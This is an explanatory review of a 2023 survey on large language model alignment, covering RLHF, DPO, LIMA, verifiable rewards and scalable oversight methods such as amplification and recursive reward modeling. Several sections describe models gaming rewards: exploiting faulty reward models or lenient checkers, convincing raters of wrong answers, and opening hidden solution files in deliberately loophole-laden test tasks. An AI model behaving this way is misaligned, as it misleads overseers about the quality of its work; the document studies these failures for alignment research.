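# The outer-alignment taxonomy in "Large Language Model Alignment: A Survey" (Shen, Jin, Xiong and co-authors, 2023)

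## What is the survey, and how does it define and divide alignment?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. During fine-tuning, its makers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, or on scores for its answers, until it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it. Training at either stage works by reducing a loss, which measures error, or increasing a reward, which measures success. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems to collect more reward. AI alignment is the effort to make such systems act as people want. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the loss or reward, because nobody knows how to write "what people want" as a formula.

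Outer alignment means making the loss or reward match what people want. Inner alignment means preventing the trained network from pursuing something else that merely coincided with success during training, which can happen even when the reward is right. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, illustrate this second failure with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent is trained to fetch a coin at the end of a level. When researchers move the coin, the agent often ignores it and runs to the end anyway, because it learned to go to the end even though the reward was correct.

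On 26 September 2023, nine researchers at Tianjin University posted *Large Language Model Alignment: A Survey*, which runs to 76 pages (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023). They saw a gap in five earlier reviews, which dealt mainly with outer alignment and often passed over inner alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network). They also wanted to bring together researchers who make language models more capable and the alignment community, many of whose proposals were still thought experiments. The survey fills the gap only partly, with about eleven pages on outer alignment and four on inner alignment, roughly in proportion to how much of each anyone had tested by 2023.

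Much of the survey's conceptual part had appeared seven weeks earlier in Xiong (2023), *Large Language Model Alignment*, an eleven-page overview in Chinese presented at a computational linguistics conference in Harbin in early August. (Deyi Xiong is the survey's corresponding author.) The overview gives the same history, the same split into outer and inner alignment, and the same definition almost word for word. It has no tree of methods, but it describes three proposals for supervising tasks that people find hard to judge. It also covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, which tunes a model to score well with a second model trained on human preferences. Xiong calls RLHF a recursive proposal with the recursion left out, which is probably the origin of the survey's term "non-recursive". The overview also reproduces a list of thirteen alignment problems,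 including "scalable oversight", which the survey expands into half of outer alignment.

### Definitions, and a complaint about one of them

The survey's history of alignment begins with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He warned in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the value alignment problem and argued that it should be part of AI research, as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. The survey then gives two definitions. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, spoke of "friendly AI" and of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want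 if it knew more and had thought longer.

Shen and colleagues prefer their own definition, under which an AI system is aligned when its outer and inner objectives both agree with human values. The outer objective is what designers specify, and the inner objective is what the system actually optimizes. They deliberately leave "human values" undefined and admit that this makes the definition imprecise. Their reasons are social as well as technical. Xiong explains them by asking whether the phrase means the values of all humanity or those of certain countries, what should happen when values conflict, and how a society can keep a small interest group from capturing the process. Because the values are undefined, the definition can be used to identify where a mismatch might arise, but not to determine whether a given model is aligned.

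Shen et al. reject Christiano's definition as "too general" because almost all AI models are trying to do what their creators want. The August overview made this claim about *any* AI system. The objection is inconsistent with the post it refers to, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, where Christiano (2018) calls the definition "significantly narrower" than some others because it leaves out the problem of working out which action is right. The definition concerns an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. For example, an AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned under this definition, even if the operator prefers oranges.

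The complaint holds only if "trying to" means something like "trained to", so that every system built for a purpose counts as trying to serve it. Christiano considers and rejects that reading because, although evolution optimized humans for reproduction, it would be wrong to say that reproduction is what motivates them. Shen and colleagues can't really hold that reading either. Two pages later they explain inner alignment as making sure that a model is "intrinsically trying" to do what its designer wants. This is Christiano's definition with the designer put in, and they treat it as hard to achieve.

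Christiano was the first to raise a fairer objection, that the definition is "extremely imprecise", since nobody knows quite how to apply "motive" to a machine, and "what H wants" is even less clear. Christiano still kept the idea, and called it "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The standard example of failure there is an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

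### What the model should be like

Because "human values" is unspecified, the survey uses a more concrete standard from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). They chose these three words because they are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want. In the survey's version, a helpful model does harmless tasks concisely, efficiently and clearly. An honest model gives accurate information, makes its uncertainty clear, and does not misrepresent its abilities. A harmless model politely refuses harmful requests and produces nothing harmful, whatever the input.

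Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks how to build a bomb, because a helpful answer would give clear instructions and a harmless one would refuse. If the model refuses, honesty requires that it not pretend to lack information it has. The survey avoids the conflict by counting an answer as helpful only when the task is harmless, and Askell and colleagues add a similar condition. But it is still hard to decide which tasks are harmless, since a quarry engineer and a novelist might ask nearly the same question. Askell and colleagues say that the best behaviour is a compromise between the goals and that what counts as harm varies with the user, the place and the time, but anyone who turns HHH into a reward has to settle such cases with a numerical score.

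They also think honesty is more objective than the other two goals, so developers may be able to train more of it without human input, for instance by checking whether a model that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. How much human feedback a method needs may therefore depend on which goal it serves. The survey's tree does not sort methods by goal and presents HHH as the common aim of everything in it.

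*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), another survey from the same year, divides the goals of alignment differently, into three levels. At the first level, a model carries out instructions. At the second, it does so in ways people like, based on preferences that are implicit in their choices. A correct answer that is too terse to be useful meets the first level but not the second. The third level is human values, which are explicit standards of good and bad for people as a whole, and the survey places HHH here. Under this scheme, training a model on which of two answers people liked aligns it with preferences, but may not involve any explicit statement of values. Shen and colleagues' survey would have benefited from this distinction, because such methods make up a large part of its taxonomy.

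Ji and colleagues, a group led from Peking University, list robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as the goals of alignment. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) describes robustness as coping with hostile inputs and recovering from bad states, interpretability as how well people can understand the reasoning behind an output, and ethicality as agreement with human values. Controllability means that people can direct and correct the system. While HHH describes how an assistant should treat its user, these four goals describe a system that its overseers can rely on and inspect. That is why interpretability is a goal of alignment here, whereas the survey makes it a separate branch of research that helps with both outer and inner alignment.

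### Why the objective is hard to get right

Shen and colleagues give several reasons why outer alignment is difficult. People struggle to define their own values. Those values have many dimensions, and it isn't clear that a model should match all of them. They differ between cultures, so choosing whose values to use is a question of fairness. They are also qualitative, while a loss or reward has to be something a computer can calculate.

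The last reason is Goodhart's law, from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a score equals an answer's true worth plus some error. The best-scoring of ten answers will mostly be a good one, but a search through ten million also selects for large errors. If errors can be larger than real differences in worth, the winner will be an answer that the score badly overrates. Ji and colleagues, citing work by Leo Gao and others, report that more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. So the problem doesn't fade as models improve, and it affects every method that trains against a stand-in for human judgement.

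### Where outer ends and inner begins

The survey advises against a strict dichotomy between outer and inner alignment because alignment failures are sometimes hard to classify. One of its own examples unintentionally illustrates this. The survey classifies specification gaming, in which a system exploits a gap between the stated objective and the intended one, as an outer alignment failure. But its discussion of inner alignment includes a game-playing AI that finds a loophole satisfying its objective while violating the spirit of the game. This is specification gaming, because the AI pursued the objective it was given and that objective was wrong.

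Ji and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless occasionally gives a detailed harmful answer. If such answers would earn a low reward, the model has learned the wrong goal, which is an inner failure. If they would earn a high reward because the people who labelled the training data favoured whatever looked most helpful, the failure is an outer one. The answer is the same in both cases, so we can only distinguish them by knowing how the training data was labelled.

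The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks the problem is more fundamental than hard cases. His *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2022) criticizes the plan of writing an objective that captures what we want, training on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. If the goal is to produce diamonds, such an AI cares about high evaluations of its diamond-making rather than diamonds themselves. It therefore has a reason to look for plans that the evaluation overrates, and a capable AI will find some. Turner compares a loss function to a chisel because it shapes how a network thinks and doesn't have to express the goal we want the network to have.

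Turner grants that not every use of the outer/inner split is equally at fault. However, the survey's definition requires that the specified objective match human values and that the system then internalize it, which is close to the plan Turner criticizes. The criticism applies less to the methods the survey catalogues, because a developer who thinks of reward as a chisel that shapes the network can still train a model on human preferences. That developer would judge success by what training on the reward does to the network, not by whether the reward captures human values. The survey's chapter on outer alignment does not address how training on the reward changes the network.

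### The tree of methods

Within outer alignment Shen and colleagues sort the methods as follows.

- **Non-recursive oversight**
  - Methods based on reinforcement learning
    - RLHF and its variants: standard RLHF; Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue system with written rules; Anthropic's version with continual retraining; SENSEI, which spreads the reward over each step of the text; a method by Baheti and others that weights training examples by their value; f-DPG, a mathematical generalization; a theory by Zhu and others joining RLHF to inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour); and inverse reward design, which starts from an expert's reward function
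    - Others: Second Thoughts, which learns from chains of text edits; reinforcement learning with synthetic feedback; directional stimulus prompting, in which a small model learns to write hints for a large one; and RL4F, in which a small model writes criticism
  - Supervised methods, which tune the model directly on examples or rankings
    - With feedback as text: Chain of Hindsight, which trains on answers paired with comments; RAFT, which keeps the answers a reward model likes; LIMA, which uses only 1,000 examples; imitation learning from language feedback; and stable alignment, which gathers data from a simulated society of models
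    - With feedback as rankings: CRINGE, which trains on examples of what not to write; two methods that lower the odds of toxic words; and SLiC, RRHF, DPO and PRO, which turn rankings or scores of answers directly into a loss
- **Scalable oversight**
  - Task decomposition: factored cognition (independent subtasks); process supervision (feedback on each step); sandwiching (hard tasks go to domain experts); iterated distillation and amplification (a model learns to imitate its own work on decomposed tasks); and recursive reward modeling (trained agents help people judge the next ones)
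  - Constitutional AI: Anthropic's method of that name and the model Dromedary, both of which generate training data from written principles
  - Debate: AI systems argue before a human judge, or with one another
  - Market making: one model predicts a person's final answer while another tries to shift the prediction
  - Proxy tasks: consistency checks on questions whose answers nobody knows

Shen and colleagues describe the top division, between non-recursive and scalable oversight, in three ways. First, they divide methods by the "upper bound of capabilities we can reach in supervision", meaning how hard a task can become before the overseer can no longer supervise it. Second, they describe non-recursive methods as learning directly from labelled human feedback, which becomes a bottleneck as models grow more capable. Third, in the caption to their taxonomy diagram, they assign non-recursive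 oversight to systems below human-level ability and scalable oversight to systems above it.

The three tests agree for plain RLHF but not for some other methods. Reinforcement learning with synthetic feedback replaces human comparisons with automatically generated ones, assuming that larger models with better prompts give better answers. It needs no labelled human preferences, so the second test would not class it as non-recursive, but the survey does. The survey also notes that any of the non-recursive methods could become a component of a scalable one. If so, a method's class depends more on how it is used than on the method itself, and a tree that places each method on a single branch cannot show this.

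The Tianjin group did not use this division in its later survey, *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, December 2024), which shares seven of the 2023 survey's nine authors. The later survey organizes the field by what can go wrong: value misalignment, attacks on models, misuse, and the risks of autonomous AI. It cites the 2023 survey as a review of alignment methods, but neither "non-recursive oversight" nor "scalable oversight" appears among its headings. Other researchers seem to have taken from the 2023 survey mostly ideas that it had itself taken from earlier work. In its comparison of existing surveys, *Beyond Intentions* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 taxonomy as a split into "external and internal alignment" and leaves out the division between the two kinds of oversight.

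## How do the methods that learn directly from human feedback work?

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and far easier than to write a formula for what makes an answer good. So RLHF builds its reward from these choices.

### RLHF, step by step

Shen and colleagues describe three steps: collecting human feedback, training a reward model on it, and fine-tuning the language model with reinforcement learning. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, also describes three steps but starts earlier, with demonstrations. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers from about 13,000 examples.

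Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from these rankings. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. For each pair of answers, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won, $y_l$ the one that lost, $r$ the reward, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the winner scores 2 points more than the loser, the reward model is in effect 88% sure of the contractor's choice, and the loss is 0.13. If the winner scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the two scores matters.

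Finally, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to score better. The quantity it tries to maximize is the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The second term is a penalty for drifting: it grows as the model makes an answer more likely than it was at the start, and $\beta$ sets the price. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that without such a penalty, models often learn to write nonsense.

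Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives a sensible answer 99% of the time and flattering gibberish 1% of the time. The reward model was never trained on flattering gibberish and gives it 3 points, against 1 for the sensible answer. Reward alone would favor gibberish. But with $\beta = 1$, a model that always writes gibberish gets a penalty of log(1/0.01), or 4.6, and scores −1.6. A model that always gives the sensible answer gets almost no penalty and scores 0.99. The highest-scoring model mixes the two, giving the sensible answer 93% of the time and gibberish 7%. If we cut $\beta$ to 0.25, the penalty for always writing gibberish falls to 1.15, and a model that does so scores 1.85, more than one that always gives the sensible answer. The penalty helps only because the starting model rarely wrote gibberish, so it does nothing about bad answers that the starting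 model already gave often.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues caution that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. Those contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

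In Sparrow, one of the variants in the survey, the reward model uses written rules to score answers, and testers try to provoke Sparrow into breaking those rules.

### DPO: the same objective without the reinforcement learning

PPO is fiddly, and the model must keep generating new answers during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed with a short derivation that a simple loss on the original comparisons can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

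For any reward, mathematicians already knew which model maximizes the RLHF objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This is where the 93% and 7% above come from. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With two answers it is easy to find, but with real text it is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to give the reward in terms of the model:

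$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The preference loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. In other words, a model's implicit reward for an answer is how much more likely it makes that answer than the starting model did. The example bears this out. The best model writes gibberish about seven times as often as the starting model, and the sensible answer slightly less often. The logarithms of those two ratios differ by 2, which is the gap between the rewards of 3 and 1.

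In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

DPO is not always equivalent to RLHF, although Shen and colleagues repeat the claim that it is. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, where people have compared only the first two and preferred the first. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has probability zero, however the rest of the probability is divided. A model that gives the third answer 90% of the time can therefore minimize the loss, even though nobody rated that answer and the starting model never gives it. RLHF rules this model out because its penalty for giving an answer the starting model never gives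 is infinite.

A second problem arises when the starting model strongly favours the answer people rejected. DPO's loss measures improvement over the starting model, so a shift from 90-to-1 in favour of the rejected answer to 80-to-10 counts as an improvement, even though the model still prefers that answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the best model under RLHF prefers the answers people preferred, an assumption that often fails in practice.

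### Learning from text, and LIMA's thousand examples

RRHF, like DPO, is in the survey's ranking-based group of supervised methods. It penalizes a model when the model's probabilities rank a set of answers differently from their reward scores. Chain of Hindsight, in the text-based group, trains a model on answers paired with comments about their quality, which teaches it to aim for good answers.

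LIMA, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), is the simplest method in the text-based group. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the last 200 themselves. They wanted to test their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style to answer in.

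They then asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, trained with RLHF | 65% |

Shen and colleagues describe LIMA's results as "on par with leading LLMs", which is too generous. LIMA's percentages include ties, so people strictly preferred GPT-4 57% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues say that people typically preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Still, LIMA was trained on a dataset one person could read in a few days, and it beat a model trained with RLHF.

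The result supports the hypothesis for style and helpfulness more than for safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model how to turn down a bad request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. It also isn't obvious that LIMA learns from feedback, since nobody comments on or ranks its outputs.

### Three entries in the wrong place

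The survey puts RAFT in its text-based group. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) have the model write several answers to each prompt, keep the one that a reward model scores highest, fine-tune on the kept answers, and repeat. The reward model in their language experiments comes from ordinary human comparisons, and the usual drift penalty is optional. This is RLHF without PPO, which saves memory because PPO typically has to keep four models loaded at once. The signal is a ranking, as the full name "Reward rAnked FineTuning" suggests, so if RAFT is a supervised method, it belongs with RRHF.

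Self-debiasing is a worse fit for the survey's group of methods that "use supervised learning to optimize LLMs". Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, state that it needs no training data and changes none of the model's parameters. It works while the model is writing. The program computes the probability of each possible next word twice, once normally and once after a line such as "The following text contains a threat:". If a word becomes more likely after that line, the program lowers its normal probability. The method has no loss function, and the only human input is the description of what to avoid. Shen and colleagues describe the procedure fairly well but put it in the wrong category.

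The third case is reinforcement learning with synthetic feedback, which is in the non-recursive class although its comparisons don't come from people. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) had five versions of the LLaMA model answer each question, from a well-prompted one with 30 billion parameters down to a barely prompted one with 7 billion. They assumed that the answers were good in that order. After filtering, they had 13,000 comparisons for training a reward model, which they then used in ordinary RLHF with PPO. People preferred the resulting model to Alpaca, a similar model trained on the outputs of InstructGPT, 55% of the time.

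Human judgement still enters through the handwritten conversations used as prompts and through a filter trained on 20,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers. But nobody judged the answers that the reward model learned from, so the method mostly avoids the usual bottleneck of human labelling. Its main limitation is that the reward model learns to prefer whatever the largest, best-prompted model tends to write, including its mistakes.

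### Do supervised methods have a lower ceiling?

Shen and colleagues conclude, without citing a source, that supervised methods generalize worse to unfamiliar data and long-term rewards, "indicating a significantly lower upper bound for optimization". Early evidence supported this. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to competitive programming. But they also found that DPO did better when its training data looked more like what the model itself was writing, which suggests that stale data was partly responsible for DPO's weaker results.

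*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline DPO, which uses answers written before training begins, with online DPO, which uses answers from the latest version of the model. It also tested versions in between and GRPO, a newer relative of PPO. All the runs started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a set of maths problems, the starting model got 47% right, offline DPO got 54%, and all the online and in-between methods, including GRPO, got between 57% and 59%. On open-ended requests, with a GPT-4 model as judge, the win rate was 53% for offline DPO, 75% for GRPO and 83% for online DPO.

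So the loss that the survey classifies as supervised learning did as well as reinforcement learning or better, once it had fresh answers to learn from. On the maths problems, refreshing them every 100 training steps was enough. Fresh answers need scoring, though, and here a reward model or an answer checker did it. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) identifies the explicit reward model as a substantial part of the advantage over offline training. Offline training improves if it uses the reward model's confidence in each preference as well as which answer won.

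The survey's claim therefore holds for methods that train once on a fixed dataset, which is how most people used DPO in 2023, but not for supervised losses in general. These experiments score single answers, so they can't settle the question about long-term rewards.

### Which problems can better RLHF fix?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could solve, and fundamental ones, which can't be fully solved without moving to a method other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the boundary isn't sharp. The tractable problems include biased raters, careless raters and poisoned data. In another example, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object because this looked like grasping to raters watching a flat image. This problem is also tractable, because the developers could have shown the raters more than a flat image.

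Showing people more doesn't help when they can't judge the task. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues call this problem fundamental, along with the fact that people can be fooled. RLHF trains models on human approval, so it rewards a wrong answer whenever that answer convinces a rater.

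Comparisons also discard information about how much better one action is than another. Suppose raters always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits and give it 0 in the rest. B averages 4 but loses 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer A. Numerical ratings would solve the problem in this example, but they take more effort and people use the scale inconsistently.

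The survey reports most of this accurately but wrongly lists one problem as tractable: reward models can generalize badly from correctly labelled data. In the September 2023 version of their paper, Casper and colleagues label this problem fundamental, though borderline, because no finite set of examples can cover every answer a model might write. The difference matters because reward hacking starts in these gaps in coverage, as with the flattering gibberish above.

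Many of the fundamental problems come from the human judgements, so dropping reinforcement learning doesn't remove them. DPO fits an implicit reward to the same comparisons, with the same blind spots. Shen and colleagues present supervised methods partly as a way around faulty reward models, but these methods avoid the problem only in the sense that there is no separate reward model to inspect.

### Rewards from a program

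Developers can train models on some tasks without human judgements. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with GRPO, made the approach famous in early 2025.

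GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, so the right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all four are right, or all wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

RLVR is now standard practice alongside RLHF. It hasn't replaced RLHF because programs can't check open-ended writing, such as a condolence letter. Lanchantin and colleagues describe reward models as the tool for open-ended requests and checkers as the tool for maths and code. A model they trained on both did better on average than models trained on either alone. In a newer compromise, a language model grades each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

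A model can't flatter a checker, but it can still exploit the checker's mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) varied the share of hacks, meaning wrong answers that pass, among the answers a checker accepted at the start. When the share was 10%, training raised both the acceptance rate and the number of correct answers. At 50%, acceptance rose while correctness fell from beginning to end. So a checker doesn't have to be perfect, but if enough wrong answers pass early on, training makes the model produce more of them.

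More accurate graders reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weaker grader, which agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, with a stronger one that agreed 92% of the time. Under the weaker grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader reduced the hacking, but throughout training it still gave credit for some criteria that the panel judged unmet.

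These measurements are hard to make because researchers seldom know an answer's true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports experiments on tasks where a program could compute it exactly, with the checker deliberately damaged in seven ways. One over-lenient checker lowered the model's true reward in every repetition, although the experiments cover only models with 4 billion parameters. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead describes text-based tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as a hidden file containing the solution, so that a program can count how often a model opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends this approach to command-line tasks.

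Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't fit naturally into the survey's taxonomy. Non-recursive methods are supposed to learn from labelled human feedback, but in RLVR people write the problems and the tests, and nobody judges the individual answers. RLVR also isn't limited by human ability, since a program can confirm a proof that no person could have found. In that respect it resembles scalable oversight, but it doesn't help people supervise tasks that programs can't check.

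The closest match is directional stimulus prompting, which Shen and colleagues list under "other" reinforcement learning methods. It trains a small model to write hints, using the task's evaluation metric as the reward. They class it as non-recursive but don't mention that this reward, too, needs no human opinion of each answer. In 2023 it was a minor exception among the many methods listed, but much of the training of reasoning models now works the same way.

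## Can people supervise harder tasks by splitting them up or by writing principles?

A program can check a proof, but only a person who has read a novel can judge a summary of it. If reading a novel takes a day, one person would need about 90 years to read one for each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Shen and colleagues classify this kind of problem under scalable oversight. The first group of methods in that category splits a task into parts that people can judge.

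### A book in pieces

The simplest version is factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, by the alignment research non-profit Ought, defines it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Shen and colleagues add that the parts are processed simultaneously, which Ought's definition doesn't require. They also cite the wrong paper, a 2020 study by Nisan Stiennon and others that applied ordinary RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts without splitting the task up. They may have confused it with a later OpenAI paper, co-written by Stiennon, that does split tasks up.

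In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole books. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, and the books averaged over 100,000, so a fixed program cut each book into passages for the model to summarize. The program then joined ten or so summaries together for the model to summarize again, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. At every level, contractors wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned from both. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which was either a passage or a batch of shorter summaries. Collecting each judgement from someone who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

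For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Many read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes at one level carry into the next. If a passage summary contains an invented event, a chapter summary that repeats it is still faithful to its source, so a contractor who sees only that source is right to approve it.

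### One round of amplification

Shen and colleagues' account of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) leaves out the human. In their version, an agent splits up a task, solves the parts, and produces training data for the next agent. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a human expert $H$ answer a question with help from several copies of an agent $X$, and train $X$ to imitate this combination, written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. The human is essential because the method has no reward function. Instead, the human implicitly defines a good answer by choosing which smaller questions to ask and how to weigh the replies.

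Suppose the question is whether a one-page summary of a 900-page novel is accurate. A round goes like this:

1. The person asks $X$ some smaller questions, such as who inherits the house, or whether the brothers really quarrel in chapter 12. After reading the replies, the person gives a verdict on the summary.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing the questions and combining the replies. It can then stand in for the person, who is too slow to produce enough examples.
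3. The stand-in and $X$ judge many more summaries together.
4. $X$ learns to give those verdicts directly, without the smaller questions.

At first $X$ gives useless replies, so the person only answers well when they could have answered alone. $X$ learns to handle those easy questions. The person can then leave them to $X$ and attempt harder ones, which gives $X$ better answers to imitate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as an extra safeguard, the person also uses the model's help to inspect the model during training.

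Christiano and colleagues tried IDA on five toy puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 expert examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training used tens of millions of solved problems. So the training loop works when someone already knows a good way to split the task. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can find good ways to split real tasks.

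### Do tasks split into independent parts?

Shen and colleagues say that splitting up a task assumes its parts can be done in parallel, and that this assumption may fail. Their example is sorting $n$ items, which takes at least $\log(n)$ steps in sequence and so can't be done entirely in parallel.

Sorting is close to the best case for splitting a task up, because two people can each sort half of a list without knowing anything about the other half, then merge the results. Sorting a million numbers takes about 18 million comparisons, but a standard parallel method with enough processors can do it in about 210 rounds.

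IDA also doesn't need the parts to be independent. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies of $X$ can work one after another. In one of their puzzles, the task is to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated, say, 40 times. The program first queries $X$ for the item's position after 20 shuffles, then for where an item starting from *that* position would be after 20 more. The second query depends on the answer to the first, but IDA still learned the task.

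Missing context is a worse problem. Wu and colleagues' model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, and summarized it as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. In a mystery, a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of what happens in chapter 30. Wu and colleagues also describe a theme, such as growing resentment, that builds through details too minor to include in a chapter summary.

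A person using IDA could fix the first kind of mistake by asking whether the scene takes place at a ball. The resentment is harder to catch because no reply mentions it, so nobody knows to ask about it. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reported in early 2024 that little safety research was still exploring direct task decomposition, because breaking every problem into simple parts is very hard in practice. Companies kept using the technique to make their products more capable, such as coding agents that divide up a job and may prompt copies of themselves.

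### Recursive reward modeling and the name "non-recursive"

Recursive reward modeling (RRM) also has a model help the person, but uses the person's judgements as a reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a series of agents. People train the first, $A_1$, without help, and then agent $A_{k-1}$ helps them judge the work of agent $A_k$.

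With the novel, $A_1$ could learn to summarize single chapters, which a person can check by reading the chapter. $A_2$ then learns to summarize the whole book. The person uses $A_1$'s chapter summaries to choose the better of two summaries by $A_2$, a reward model learns from these choices, and $A_2$ trains against the reward model. In the next round, $A_2$ could help people judge $A_3$, an agent that writes novels. Novel writing is Leike and colleagues' own example. In it, an assistant extracts the plot, follows the characters and checks the grammar so that the user doesn't have to read every draft in full.

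Leike and colleagues call RRM a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation, and Shen and colleagues describe it similarly. In the usual form of IDA, $X$ copies what the person and their helpers produce. But in RRM the person only has to recognize the better of two summaries, so $A_2$ can learn to write a summary that neither the person nor $A_1$ could have written.

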